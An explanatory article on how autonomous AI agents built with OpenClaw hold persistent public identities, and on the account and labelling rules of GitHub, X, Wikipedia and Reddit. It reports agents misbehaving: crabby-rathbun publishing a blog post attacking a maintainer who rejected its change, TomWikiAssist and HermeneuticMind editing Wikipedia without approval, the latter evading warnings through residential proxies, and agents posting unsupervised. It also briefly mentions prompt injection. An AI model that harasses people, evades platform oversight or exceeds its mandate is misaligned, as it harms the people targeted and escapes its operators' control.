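# Persistent public identities for autonomous AI agents on human platforms

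## Agents, accounts and operators: the parts of a public identity

An autonomous AI agent is an AI system that takes many actions online with little or no human approval of each one. Unlike a chatbot, which answers whoever is typing to it, an agent gets a task, such as finding and fixing bugs in software, and then reads files, runs commands, fills in web forms and posts messages until it finishes or its operator steps in. The operator is the person or organisation that starts the agent and can stop it. Agents now work publicly on sites made for people, including GitHub, where programmers store code and review each other's changes, and social networks such as X and Reddit. They have usernames and profile pictures there, and some have built up months of posts or accepted work.

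Willison (2026), in *4 posts tagged “openclaw”*, describes the case that made the subject pressing. In February 2026, the GitHub account crabby-rathbun opened a pull request (a proposed change) to matplotlib, a Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer who reviews such changes and decides which to accept, closed it. The agent behind the account replied with a link to a blog post it had written attacking Shambaugh. The account name did not help identify whose agent it was.

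### A short history of OpenClaw

The agent in that case appears to have run on OpenClaw, a free program that connects a language model to a person's computer and chat apps. According to *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it on 24 November 2025 as a weekend project named Clawdbot. That first version ran on a Mac, took instructions over WhatsApp and used Anthropic's Claude models. The name was a pun on Claude, and Steinberger recalls in the post *Introducing OpenClaw* that Anthropic's legal team "politely asked us to reconsider". The project became Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw a few days later.

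Li and colleagues count 60,000 new stars (GitHub's bookmarks, a rough gauge of popularity) in the four days after the last renaming, and by 3 March OpenClaw had more stars than any other software project on the site. Steinberger joined OpenAI in mid-February (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*), with a promise that a foundation would look after the program. That foundation is now a US non-profit. OpenClaw's post announcing it gave a figure of 4.5 million new agents a week but didn't explain how they were counted. Version 2.0 followed at the end of August and changed the memory, automation and security features, among others (InfoQ, 2026, *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents*). Some of the file names and defaults below differ in older versions.

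OpenClaw's most important feature for identity is that it runs on the operator's own laptop or rented server, with the operator's own keys. Stopping an agent is therefore up to whoever controls that machine, not the project that publishes the software.

### Five things that "identity" can mean

The question "who is crabby-rathbun?" could be about any of five things. The model is the trained system that produces the words. The running instance is a particular process on a particular machine. The persona is the name, voice and history that an agent presents to others, whichever model produces the words. The account is the login on a platform, with its username, permissions and record of activity. The operator is whoever runs the agent.

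An agent, its account and its operator are loosely connected. In an invented example, Marta, a translator, runs an agent named Pip that corrects spelling mistakes in software manuals on GitHub.

| Part | In the example | A change that leaves the other four alone |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A Claude model | Marta switches to a cheaper model from another company |
| Running instance | A process on Marta's laptop | She stops it and starts Pip on a rented server |
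| Persona | Pip: terse, polite, with three months of notes | Marta rewrites the persona and Pip turns sarcastic |
| Account | The GitHub username pip-corrects | GitHub suspends it and Pip carries on as pip-corrects-2 |
| Operator | Marta | Marta gives her brother control of the machine and every login |

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, make similar distinctions for agents inside companies. They separate the model, the configured agent (including its persona), the running process and the authority that a person has delegated to it, and they warn that confusing these leads people to choose the wrong fix. For example, a certificate for a running process proves which process is communicating but doesn't guarantee what it will do next.

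Changing the model is easy by design. OpenClaw first ran only on Claude, but by the time it took its present name it worked with models from several companies. For Marta, the choice of model is a matter of price and quality. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) warns that under existing schemes an attacker could earn a good reputation with a valid identity and then quietly swap in a malicious model. Even without fraud, people who trust Pip for its three months of careful corrections may be trusting a record that another model produced.

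Otsuka and colleagues point out that the same configuration can also run as thousands of processes at once. If Marta starts a second copy of Pip with the same files and login, both copies post from one account, and the profile page looks the same.

The operator is the hardest part of an agent's public identity for outsiders to see, but it matters most when something goes wrong. An agent has no legal personhood, so responsibility has to fall on a person or an organisation.

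Several of these changes look the same to someone who can see only the agent's posts. If Pip turns rude, Marta may have changed the model or edited the persona, or somebody may have stolen the login. Or a stranger may have planted instructions in a web page that Pip read while working, an attack known as prompt injection.

### How a persona outlasts a session

A language model starts each session with no record of the last one. Pip still seems to be the same Pip every morning, because OpenClaw puts the same text in front of the model each time it starts. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a page by a research lab that runs several such agents, calls this set of text files a scaffold. The files sit together in one folder, the workspace, and OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* lists what goes where:

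- `SOUL.md` is the persona file, a text file the agent reads at each start that sets out who it is: tone, opinions, boundaries.
- `IDENTITY.md` has the agent's name, its general "vibe" and an emoji.
- `AGENTS.md` holds operating instructions, including how to use the other files.
- `USER.md`, which is optional, describes the operator's preferences and current projects.
- A `memory` folder holds one file of notes per day, and `MEMORY.md` holds the facts and decisions worth keeping for longer.

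The agent writes much of what is in its memory files. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* contains the lines "Each session, you wake up fresh. These files _are_ your memory." A July 2026 version of OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md* instructs the agent to write anything somebody asks it to remember to a file, because "mental notes" disappear at the next restart. If Marta tells Pip on Monday that a project uses British spelling and Pip does not write it down, Pip will get it wrong again on Thursday.

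The persona is only text, so it is easy to change. OpenClaw's guide to the persona file includes a prompt that an operator can paste into a chat to make the agent rewrite its own file. The new version calls for strong opinions and shorter answers, and permits swearing. The agent may also edit the file unprompted. The template includes a request to tell the user when this happens, but a model can fail to follow it. To check for changes, an operator can keep the workspace in git, a program that stores successive versions of files and shows what changed between them. OpenClaw already recommends a private git repository for backup.

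OpenClaw's instructions are to load the long-term memory file only in the main private session, never in group chats, because the file may hold private details about the operator. Pip therefore has less information available in a group than it has alone with Marta. If Pip seems to have forgotten a fact in a group chat, that doesn't necessarily mean it is a different agent.

OpenClaw uses scheduled tasks to make the agent act, since the text files only give it a character. Through the first half of 2026 the main task was the "heartbeat", which gave the model a turn at regular intervals to check for anything that needed attention. The default interval in OpenClaw's April documentation was 30 minutes, or an hour with some Anthropic logins. Ordinary automation jobs have since replaced the heartbeat, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*. A new installation still gets one such job, a "Proactive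 check" that normally runs every 30 minutes and that the operator can edit or delete. The July instructions for this job suggested looking at email, the calendar and social media mentions, and told the agent to ask before sending "emails, tweets, public posts". The software does not enforce that instruction, so if the operator removes it or the agent ignores it, the account can post with nobody watching.

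The last part of a public identity is the saved login. OpenClaw keeps a separate browser profile for the agent, and OpenClaw's *Browser login* recommends that the operator sign in to each site by hand in that profile, because automated logins often trigger a site's bot defences. The profile keeps its data between sessions, so the agent can return to a site without logging in again. OpenClaw stores credentials for chat services in its settings or in a separate folder, and it warns operators not to copy its credentials folder into the workspace backup.

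This separation means that the persona and the account can be moved independently. An operator who copies the workspace to a new computer gets Pip's voice and notes there, but has to move or renew the logins separately. The persona can also move from OpenClaw to other agent software. Nous Research offers a tool that copies `SOUL.md` into its own agent software, Hermes, and converts the memory files to Hermes's format. Either the persona or the account can also be stolen alone. A thief with the workspace can imitate Pip from another account, and a thief with the login can post as pip-corrects in any voice. An operator should guard both, and should know which has leaked before deciding what to change.

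### Three ways to hold an account

An agent can have its own account. GitHub calls this a machine account, which a human sets up for automated tasks and is responsible for. Onlookers see a username, a picture and a history that belong to no particular person, plus whatever the operator chose to write in the profile. If the operator wrote nothing useful, onlookers have to guess. Willison's first clues about crabby-rathbun were the style of the pull request and the crab, shrimp and lobster emoji on the account's profile, which matched the crustacean theme of OpenClaw's successive names.

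An agent can also act through its operator's account. OpenClaw allows this by letting the agent use the browser where the operator is already signed in, though its documentation reserves this option for cases where the existing logins matter and the operator is at the computer to approve the connection. An onlooker then sees Marta's name, photograph and ten years of history alongside Pip's words, and there may be no sign that software wrote them. Giving the agent a separate browser profile does not prevent this, because Marta can sign in to her own account there as easily as to Pip's.

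Nobody has a good count of how common this is on public sites. Amplifying's *OpenClaw*, an entry in a tracker that follows 44 agents, reported no detectable signal tying any public GitHub work to OpenClaw. Given crabby-rathbun and the program's popularity, this more likely means that OpenClaw agents' work looks like everyone else's than that they do little on GitHub. Inside companies, Otsuka and colleagues report that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while the others run them on shared keys (45.6%) or human staff's credentials. Company systems differ from Reddit, so this is at best a hint that borrowing a human's login is the easy default.

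The remaining arrangement is an application identity, which the platform issues for software. The operator registers an application and receives a token, a long secret string that the agent presents in place of a username and password. *Credentials & Secrets*, a guide to OpenClaw's security, lists bot tokens for Telegram and Discord among the things the program stores. Because the account is registered as software, the platform can label it as such without relying on the operator's honesty. Onlookers see the application's name and any label the platform shows, but they may not see the operator's name. The application can do only what the platform allows applications to do.

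One agent can use an application identity on Discord, a machine account on GitHub and Marta's own login for email. It can also speak either for itself or for her. OpenClaw's persona template has the agent speak as itself in group chats "unless the user asks you to send or post on their behalf", so one request from Marta can change who readers think is speaking.

### Four questions a platform can ask

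A platform or project deciding what to do about an account can ask whether the account is automated, whether a human is behind it, who that human is, and how many accounts that human has. These are separate questions, though people tend to treat them as one. Each has its own kind of check, and a good answer to one can leave the others unanswered.

An account label is a visible mark that software runs the account. If pip-corrects has a truthful label, readers can tell that the account is automated, but they learn nothing about Marta from the label.

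To find out whether there is a human, a platform can use a liveness check, which tests whether a living person is present at the device, for example by asking for a selfie video. Marta can pass the check and hand the account to Pip a minute later. It is useful for the platform to know that a person was present for the check, but it still doesn't know who writes the posts.

The platform needs identity verification, a check that ties the account to a named legal person, to find out which human is behind it. Someone in Shambaugh's position would want this after an attack. It is also the most demanding check for operators, including honest ones who have reasons to stay anonymous. Identity verification does not show whether a post is automated. When Pip posts through Marta's own verified account, the account correctly names Marta but gives readers the false impression that she is the one posting.

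How many accounts someone holds is a separate question, and a platform can sometimes answer it without knowing the person's name. Proof of personhood is evidence that an account belongs to a distinct human, without necessarily identifying them, and a platform can use it to limit each person to one account or a few. Counting matters more for agents than it did for people because agents are so easy to copy, which lets one party pose as many in what is called a sybil attack. Ramil and colleagues assume an attacker who can register valid identities and copy models at negligible cost, which seems fair given that copying an agent can be as simple as duplicating a folder.

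Which of the four questions to ask depends on what the account is for. A maintainer reviewing a spelling correction can judge the correction itself, and may only want to know whether a person will answer if there is a problem. A forum that ranks posts by votes has much more reason to care how many accounts one person runs. Marta could run forty Pips, each honestly labeled and with a real person behind it, and have them all vote for the same post. A platform that checked only whether each account was automated and had a person behind it would find nothing wrong.

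## Opening an account for an agent

GitHub, X and Wikipedia all require a human behind an automated account and expect that person to take responsibility for it. They differ in how much they find out about the person and in what the agent can do with the account.

### GitHub's machine accounts

GitHub's terms of service, effective 27 April 2026, allow only humans to create accounts. An agent with a browser could probably fill in the sign-up form, but Marta would break the terms by letting Pip do it. She can instead set up a machine account for Pip if she accepts the terms on the account's behalf, gives a valid email address and takes responsibility for what the account does. Other people may also direct the agent, but the owner remains "ultimately responsible for the machine's actions".

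Marta may have one free machine account in addition to her free personal one. She may use it only for automated tasks, so if she wants to talk to a maintainer herself, she should use her personal account.

After signing up, she creates a personal access token and gives it to Pip. sv0's *GitHub Bot Identity* (2026), a software project's research note, warns that such a token can stay valid until somebody revokes it. It adds that a machine account looks like any other user's, without the "[bot]" badge that applications get. GitHub's own list of account types is consistent with this. It has user, organisation and enterprise accounts but no separate type for machines, so a machine account is an ordinary user account. A maintainer therefore can't tell from pip-corrects' account type whether Marta followed the rules, or whether there is an agent at all.

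GitHub itself may not know much more. The only personal detail it requires is an email address. A real name is optional unless the person pays for the account or signs up on behalf of a company.

Marta could instead let Pip work through her personal account. The terms would still make her responsible for everything that happens under her login, and any complaint about Pip would damage the account she uses for her own work.

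### GitHub Apps and the vendors' own agents

An operator can also register a GitHub App, which is GitHub's form of application identity. The owner of a repository (a project's store of code and its history) installs the App, chooses which repositories it can reach, and can limit what it does there, for example to reading files. The App's tokens are short-lived, an hour according to sv0, so a thief has less time to use a stolen one. GitHub recommends Apps for long-running automation, partly because an App keeps working after the person who installed it leaves the organisation. GitHub also shows when an App is acting on a user's behalf, whereas GitHub's older OAuth apps can act for a user without any such indication.

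An App suits an agent that works for one team. It is a poor fit for Pip, because Pip offers corrections to many projects and each maintainer would have to install the App first. An agent that turns up uninvited, as crabby-rathbun did at matplotlib, more or less has to use a user account.

Users don't open an account for the coding agents that GitHub offers as a service. Marta would give a task to Copilot, GitHub's own agent, and it would open the pull request. According to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026), each commit (a saved set of changes) lists Copilot as the author and the person who gave it the task as co-author, and links to the session logs. GitHub now also credits the pull requests to "username with Copilot", and a search for someone's pull requests includes those that Copilot opened for them, according to *Copilot-authored pull requests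 now included in author searches* (2026).

Copilot's commits have carried a "Verified" mark since April. GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026) describes this as confirmation that the agent made the commit and that nobody has tampered with it. The mark doesn't verify who assigned the task. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* describes separate limits on users. The agent ignores comments from anyone without permission to change the repository, and whoever asks for a pull request can't also approve it.

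GitHub also offers agents from Anthropic and OpenAI on similar terms. When a user enables one, GitHub installs an App for it, named "anthropic code agent" or "openai code agent". GitHub's *About third-party coding agents* notes that these Apps don't appear in the account's list of installed Apps, although their actions appear in the audit log. An administrator who checks only the list could mistakenly conclude that no such agent has access.

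For outsiders, the vendors' agents have one big advantage over a machine account, because GitHub records who gave the task even if that person would not have mentioned it. But the record gives only a GitHub username, and finding the person behind it can be as hard as before.

### X: bots without passwords, and the ban on browser automation

X lets developers create bot accounts through its API, the interface that programs use to work with the site. Such a bot has a handle and a display name like any other account, but no password, and nobody can log in to it. It belongs to a developer's project, and the only way to act as the bot is with a token. X labels the account "Automated by @owner", where @owner is the handle of the account that owns the application. If Marta created Pip this way, readers could click through from Pip's account to hers.

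X displays a bot's token once, and the operator can't retrieve it later. Each bot has one working token, so issuing a new one cancels the old one. If a program asks X to create a bot that the project already has, X returns the same bot with a new token, which also cancels the old one. If Marta's set-up script makes that request every time Pip starts, starting a second copy of Pip will cut off the first, and she will see the first copy's requests fail for no obvious reason. Cancelling the token is also a good emergency stop, because it works even if Marta can't reach the server that Pip runs on, and Marta can still use the account later.

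A project gets one of these bots by default. The bot's token only allows it to read posts, read and send direct messages, and upload media. Requesting any other permission, including public posting, produces an error. These permissions are enough for an agent that answers questions in private messages, but not for one meant to build a public record of posts.

To run an agent on X, the operator needs an ordinary X account that software controls through the API. X's developer guidelines require the operator to turn on the account's "Automated" label, state in the bio who runs it, and link it to an account that a human manages. Replies written by AI need X's approval before launch. An approved agent may reply only to people who have engaged with it first, and only once per interaction. It may not like posts.

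All of this has to go through the official API. X prohibits scraping and browser automation, and the penalty is permanent suspension. An OpenClaw agent that works through its browser profile would break this rule. Marta can sign in by hand to get Pip past the login page, but Pip's clicking and typing afterwards is still browser automation, and an honest label doesn't make it acceptable.

X wrote these guidelines for developers who use its API, so an operator who has only used the browser may not have seen them. But the ban has no exception for careful or occasional use. An operator who ignores it may go undetected for months and then lose the account, along with its followers and history. It makes more sense to arrange API access before the agent builds a following. The free tier covers only non-commercial use. Marta could also post Pip's drafts herself, if she is happy for the account to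 be hers rather than Pip's.

### Wikipedia's approval procedure

Wikipedia was regulating bots long before language models could write an article. Its procedure is also much more demanding than GitHub's or X's, because volunteers examine what each bot will do before it starts. Wikipedia's bot policy for the English edition, as it stood in 2024, would take Marta through these steps:

1. She edits Wikipedia herself for a while. Applicants should be editors in good standing, with experience of the kind of task they want to automate.
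2. She opens a separate account for the bot, with a name such as PipBot that makes clear it is automated. The bot's user page has to identify her own account prominently.
3. She files a public request that sets out precisely what the bot will do, how often it will run and whether she will supervise it. She links to discussions showing that other editors want the task done.
4. A member of the Bot Approvals Group, a set of technically experienced volunteers, usually allows a short trial. Marta checks the bot's edits during the trial and repairs its mistakes, and other editors can comment.
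5. The group approves or declines the task. After an approval, a bureaucrat (an editor who can assign user rights) gives the account the bot flag. The flag lifts some technical limits and hides the bot's edits from the default list of recent changes.

The approval covers only the task in the request, and a completely new task usually needs its own approval. Marta remains responsible for repairing any damage the bot causes, keeping it to a reasonable speed (normally no more than 20 edits a minute) and answering questions about it promptly and politely. She should answer from her own account, not through the bot. Any administrator can block a bot that is running without approval.

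Pip would have trouble getting approved. The policy bars unsupervised bots from making changes that depend on context, such as correcting spelling or converting between British and American English, because they could produce false positives, such as "correcting" a misspelling in a quotation that should stay as it is. A current language model would handle many of these cases better than the scripts the policy was written for, but Marta would still have to show that no false positives would occur or win the community's agreement to run Pip anyway.

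More fundamentally, the procedure assumes that the operator can describe the bot's job in advance, which is hard to do when the agent chooses its own articles and decides what to write.

### AI agents on Wikipedia in 2026

The best-documented agent on Wikipedia began editing without applying first. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that an account of that name started editing in the first week of March 2026, mostly on AI safety and long-term forecasting. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* reports that it created several articles, including ones on Constitutional AI and Scalable Oversight. Volunteers who check new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March.

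The agent then replied that it was built with Claude and ran on OpenClaw. It disclosed on its user page that an AI agent operated the account and wrote, "I take responsibility for verifying the accuracy and sourcing of all content I add." This was honest about the automation, but it made the agent the responsible party, a role for which the bot policy requires a human editor's account.

An editor blocked TomWikiAssist indefinitely over unapproved bot scripts, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook*. The agent accepted this reason in a post on its blog: "I hadn't filed for approval, I was editing at scale, I got blocked. Fair." Blocked accounts can usually still write on their talk page, and the agent answered questions on its page and then posted a complaint there about an editor's conduct. It lost access to that page as well.

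On 19 March editors reported another suspected agent, HermeneuticMind. It had ignored warnings and had been editing a range of articles through residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from home internet connections. Editors blocked it too.

In October of that year, the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, announced that it had found edits by agents it believes OpenAI operated. The Foundation had to investigate to connect the edits to a company. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that the agents had not gone through disclosure and approval, and that some of the edits were attempts to use a citation tool to fetch data from other sites. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the Foundation as saying that almost all of the edits were tests and that they were not on pages general readers see.

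The approval procedure did not keep these agents out, because it only filters people who apply, and an agent can register as an ordinary editor and start work. The Wikipedian points out that TomWikiAssist, although its blog used the phrase "at scale", edited at a pace and volume a human could match, so it lacked the speed that gives away older bots. Volunteers caught it by recognizing AI prose. The procedure did help afterwards, because editors could cite a clear ground for the block without arguing about the quality of the articles.

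Editors have since tightened the content guideline, which had prohibited only using AI to write new articles from scratch. According to Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, the new guideline still lets editors use a language model to suggest refinements to their own writing if they review the result and the model adds no content of its own. A request to run an article-writing agent would now be subject to this guideline as well as the bot policy.

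### Websites

An agent that has lost its account elsewhere can still publish on a website. TomWikiAssist's blog, hosted on GitHub, continued after Wikipedia blocked the agent. The post attacking Shambaugh was also on GitHub, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer*.

Opening such a site takes no more identification than opening a GitHub account. The same terms apply, and they make the user responsible for the content and "any harm resulting from it". So if Marta gives Pip a GitHub login, she may also be giving it somewhere to publish, even if she only wants it to correct spelling. She should check what Pip's token allows and occasionally look through the account's repositories for a site she didn't ask for.

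To get an address such as pip-corrects.com, a buyer goes through a registrar, a company that sells domain names. For .com and similar endings, ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names, contractually requires registrars to collect the buyer's name, postal address, email address and phone number. Registrars must confirm that the email address or phone number works, but the contracts don't require them to check an identity document. A registrar therefore tends to have more information than GitHub does, though buyers can often get away with giving a false name. Public lookups usually hide a private buyer's details.

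### A responsible human whom nobody has identified

Suppose Marta registers pip-corrects with a throwaway email address and leaves the profile blank, and Pip later publishes a false accusation against a maintainer. GitHub's terms make Marta responsible and give GitHub good grounds to suspend the account, but they don't identify her. The maintainer sees only a username, and GitHub may have little more than an email address that nobody reads.

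X's rules can fail in the same way. The "Automated by @owner" label links to another X account, which helps if that account shows Marta's name and history, but much less if she opened it the same afternoon. Wikipedia also lets operators be pseudonymous, but an operator who has gone through approval at least has an editing record to protect, and other editors know where to send questions.

TomWikiAssist's case shows how awkward it is to identify an agent's operator once something has gone wrong. The agent gave its alleged operator's full name on its talk page. Editors couldn't easily check the name, since models can generate false ones, and Wikipedia has strict rules against revealing people's identities. A person was evidently involved, because a string of characters that makes Claude-based systems stop responding worked once and then failed, and an editor found evidence on GitHub that the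 operator had changed the agent's code in between. The Wikipedian contacted the person believed to be the operator but had received no reply when it published its article.

A platform or project can look for the warning signs before any harm occurs. The profile may link to no human's account, or to one with no history of its own. Questions addressed to the operator may get answers only from the agent. These signs don't prove bad faith, since many people leave their profiles blank. An honest operator can easily avoid suspicion by naming a personal account on the agent's profile and registering with an email address they read.

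| Account | Who may register it | What the platform knows of the owner | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub machine account | A human, with one free machine account each | A valid email address; billing details if the account is paid | An ordinary user profile |
| GitHub App | Someone with a GitHub account | Whatever GitHub has on that account | The App's name, and the user's if it acts for one |
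| Copilot's agent on GitHub | No registration; a user with access gives it a task | Which user gave the task | Copilot as author of the commit, the user as co-author |
| X bot created through the API | A developer with a project, one bot by default | Which X account owns the application | "Automated by @owner" |
| Ordinary X account run through the API | A developer who follows the automation rules | Which human-managed account it is linked to | An "Automated" label and the operator's name in the bio, if the operator complies |
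| Wikipedia bot | An experienced editor, after approval of the task | The operator's Wikipedia account and editing record | A bot name, the operator's account and the approval request |
| Website on GitHub | Anyone with a GitHub account | The same as for the GitHub account | Whatever the site's owner chooses to publish |
| Website with its own .com address | Anyone who buys the domain | Name, postal address, email and phone number, mostly unchecked | Usually no personal details of a private buyer |

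## Labelling an account as automated

An operator can mark an agent's profile to show that software runs the account. Several large platforms have a standard label for this, and some require it. The platforms differ in who turns the label on and how much readers can learn from it about the operator. Most also have separate rules for pictures, videos and posts made with AI, and an account can need one kind of mark without the other.

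### X's "Automated" label

In March 2020 Twitter, as X was then called, began requiring bot operators to state in the bio or elsewhere on the profile that the account was a bot and who was responsible for it. Operators could word this however they liked, so readers could easily miss it. Twitter started testing a standard label in September 2021 and offered it to all automated accounts in February 2022.

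X's *About automated account labels*, a help page that still refers to the test group, explains that the label appears under the bot's name and handle, and sometimes on its posts too. The operator turns the label on, which also publicly links the bot to an account that a person runs. According to X's developer instructions, if Pip is an ordinary account that an app controls through the API, Marta would sign in as Pip, open "Your account" in the settings, choose "Automation" and link her own account.

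The bio requirement from 2020 still applies to labelled accounts, and X suggests wording such as "Bot by @yourcompany". The bio can name the person or company behind the account, while the label only links to another handle.

X's pages differ on whether the label is compulsory. Its developer guidelines require the label and prohibit "hiding bot identity", but its settings instructions say only that developers "can" label a bot. X's *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, cover spam, replies and automated likes in detail but don't mention the label. They list penalties for breaking X's rules on automation, including removing an account's posts from search results and suspending the account. Marta should assume the label is compulsory, since X could hold her to the developer guidelines.

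The label is a setting, so anyone who can open Pip's settings may be able to turn it off. Marta should occasionally check the profile from another account to make sure the label is still there and still links to her.

### Reddit's [App] label

Reddit announced its labels on 25 March 2026. In a post reproduced on Reddit's *r/RDDT* (2026), the company's forum for investors, chief executive Steve Huffman told users to "assume that anyone you're talking to is a human unless otherwise labeled". This goes further than X's rule because it invites users to draw a conclusion from a missing label.

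Reddit had already been labelling content from some apps, and from 31 March it put the labels on account profiles, as Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) explains. Apps built with Reddit's Developer Platform are marked "Developer Platform App", and other automated accounts that follow the rules are marked "App". Operators can register to get a label, but Reddit also looks for automated accounts itself and notifies their owners, so an account can get a label that its operator didn't request.

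Readers learn less about the operator on Reddit than they would on X. A screenshot published by Foundation, a marketing agency, shows that the opened label on a bot called TextDetectorBot contains the words "This account is automated", the month it joined and a link to general information about apps, but not the owner's name. Registration gives Reddit a way to contact the developer, but a user with a complaint has to go through Reddit or hope that the developer has left an address.

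Reddit's March announcement set no deadline for registering. Developers who registered by the end of June might be able to claim a "porting bounty", but operators would not lose their accounts for missing that date.

Reddit has since made registration a firmer obligation. In a clarification of its Rule 8 ("Don't break the site"), it defines "app" to include AI agents and says that apps must identify themselves and register to remain in good standing. An agent may have a single labelled account, but Marta has to open Pip's herself because Reddit prohibits using scripts or AI to create accounts. Reddit's *Responsible Builder Policy* also bars apps from getting around any label that Reddit applies. Penalties include cancelling an app's access tokens and suspending its account, and they can extend to "associated accounts", which could include Marta's own.

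In August, The Next Web (2026) reported that Reddit was further restricting its public API and that third-party apps would have to move to the Developer Platform. This could matter more than the label for someone like Marta. Pip runs on her laptop and works across several sites, so it is a poor fit for a platform designed for apps that run inside Reddit.

It is hard to tell how often Reddit has acted against accounts solely for lacking a label. Social Media Today reported in the spring that unlabelled bots would face restrictions and possibly bans. News coverage usually quotes a figure of 100,000 account removals a day, but PPC Land (2026) corrected its article to clarify that these removals came from a long-standing operation against spam and malicious bots. That operation began before the label existed, so the figure doesn't measure how well Reddit enforces the labelling rule.

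### Mastodon and Bluesky

Mastodon is a network of independently run servers that exchange posts. Users can mark an account as a bot by ticking a box in the profile settings, which adds a badge to the profile. Mastodon then sends other servers the account type "Service" instead of "Person", which other software can use to filter out bots. The flag doesn't identify the operator, and each server's administrators decide whether to require it and what to do about accounts that omit it.

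On Bluesky, an operator can declare an account a bot by attaching a label to its profile. Independent labelling services can also label other people's accounts, but only users who subscribe to a service see its labels. A volunteer could mark Pip as a bot without Marta's agreement, and most of Pip's readers might never see the label. Bluesky's guidance for developers is stricter about behaviour than about labels. It allows a bot to reply to, like or repost only people who have tagged it, and Bluesky may take down bots that approach people uninvited.

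### Labels for AI-generated people and posts

In May 2026 Instagram tested an "AI creator" label, which told readers that a profile posted content "generated or modified with AI", rather than that the account itself was automated. But creators could choose whether to turn it on, as Hill pointed out in *Instagram tests an ‘AI creator’ badge and leaves it up to creators*. It was also unclear who should. Instagram aimed the label at accounts that "regularly" create content with AI, and Digital Camera World asked in *This optional Instagram “AI creator” label* what counts as regularly and how much of a picture AI has to have made.

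On 31 August Instagram renamed the label "AI-generated profile" and narrowed it to accounts where the person presented as the owner is AI-generated, which is much easier to judge than how much AI someone uses. According to TechRepublic's *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real* (2026), an account that leaves off a required label stays up, but Instagram limits recommendations of its posts in places such as Reels and Explore, where influencers find new followers. The owner can restore the account's reach by adding the label or winning an appeal. Turning the label on voluntarily doesn't reduce reach.

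On 2 December, Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, extended the same approach to individual posts. Its earlier rules required a content label on realistic AI video and audio, but Meta's help page from the spring exempted images. The new rules also cover photorealistic images. According to Sunnetci's report, *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels* (2026), creators don't have to label cartoons, other clearly stylised material or minor AI edits.

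Facebook made matching changes. Hutchinson (2026), in *Facebook expands AI disclosures*, reports that Facebook will stop recommending posts in which it detects unlabelled realistic AI content, and will restrict the whole profile or Page if the label is repeatedly omitted. Facebook is also introducing an "AI-generated Page" tag and will limit the reach of Pages that regularly show an AI-generated person without the tag.

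All of this depends on Meta detecting the AI content, and Instagram acknowledges that its automated systems miss some of it. In *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, Harrison Dupré (2026) is doubtful about enforcement and points to the fake veterans and faith healers already common on Meta's platforms.

X is also testing content labels. Hutchinson (2026), in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*, describes examples that X showed in November. An automated system tags a post and gives its reasons for suspecting AI, so the poster can dispute the details. X hopes to use the disputes to improve its detection. These tags are separate from the "Automated" label on a profile, and one account could have both.

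The two kinds of label come apart because software can publish things that AI didn't make, and people can publish things that it did:

| | AI made the content | AI did not make the content |
|---|---|---|
| **Software runs the account** | Pip writes and posts its own comments | A script posts earthquake alerts from a public feed |
| **A person runs the account** | A photographer posts AI-generated portraits | Marta posts her holiday photographs |

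The earthquake script needs an account label on X or Reddit, but a content label on its alerts would be wrong. The AI portraits need a content label instead of an account label. Pip's comments need an account label and, in principle, a content label too, though Meta's December rules cover realistic images, video and audio, not text.

### Four hard cases

The rules work well for accounts that clearly belong in one box of the table. Many agent accounts don't.

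**A person approves every draft.** Suppose Pip writes replies and Marta reads each one before it goes out. If she copies the text and posts it herself, she is running the account, and neither X's nor Reddit's account label seems to apply. Huffman called people using AI to write a "gray area" and left communities to set their own standards. If Pip posts through the API after Marta taps "approve", software performs the action, and X's guidelines have no exemption for drafts a person has approved. Reddit may be more flexible, since Huffman indicated, according to PPC Land, that it would try to distinguish fully automated accounts from those over which a person keeps meaningful control.

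The more carefully Marta reads the drafts, the more meaningful her control over the account is. Someone who approves 300 drafts an hour is barely involved, but their account may look the same to readers as one whose owner rewrites every second sentence. Marta can avoid this problem by putting "drafted by an AI agent, approved by Marta" in her bio, which would be accurate on any platform.

**A scheduled post.** Marta writes a post on Monday and a scheduling tool publishes it on Thursday. X describes an account with the "Automated" label as "not human-run", which would be false here because only the timing is automatic. X's permission for bots to post on a schedule applies to accounts that are already automated, so it doesn't make Marta's account one of them.

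Reddit is riskier for Marta, because it says the [App] label is for accounts that "use automation in allowed ways", which could include using a scheduling tool. PPC Land gives the similar example of a moderator who scripts repetitive chores but writes every comment by hand, and who could still get the label. Postpone, which sells scheduling software, interprets the label as being for services such as translation bots and moderation tools, but it has an interest in that reading. If Reddit labels Marta's account by mistake, she should contest it quickly, since readers will otherwise think a machine wrote her posts.

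**An agent on its owner's account.** Here Pip and Marta both post from Marta's personal account. If the account is labelled as automated, readers will think that software wrote Marta's posts. If it isn't, they will think that Marta wrote Pip's.

Reddit has the clearest rule. Its Responsible Builder Policy bans "mixed use accounts", whereas in March Reddit only encouraged people to keep separate accounts for automation and personal use. X requires developers whose apps act through someone's account to describe the automated actions, get the person's express consent and stop when asked. This protects Marta from an app that does more than she expected, but it doesn't help her readers, who can't see that she consented. Moving Pip to its own account solves the problem on both platforms. If she can't do that, she could have Pip sign each post, though the shared account would still break Reddit's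 policy.

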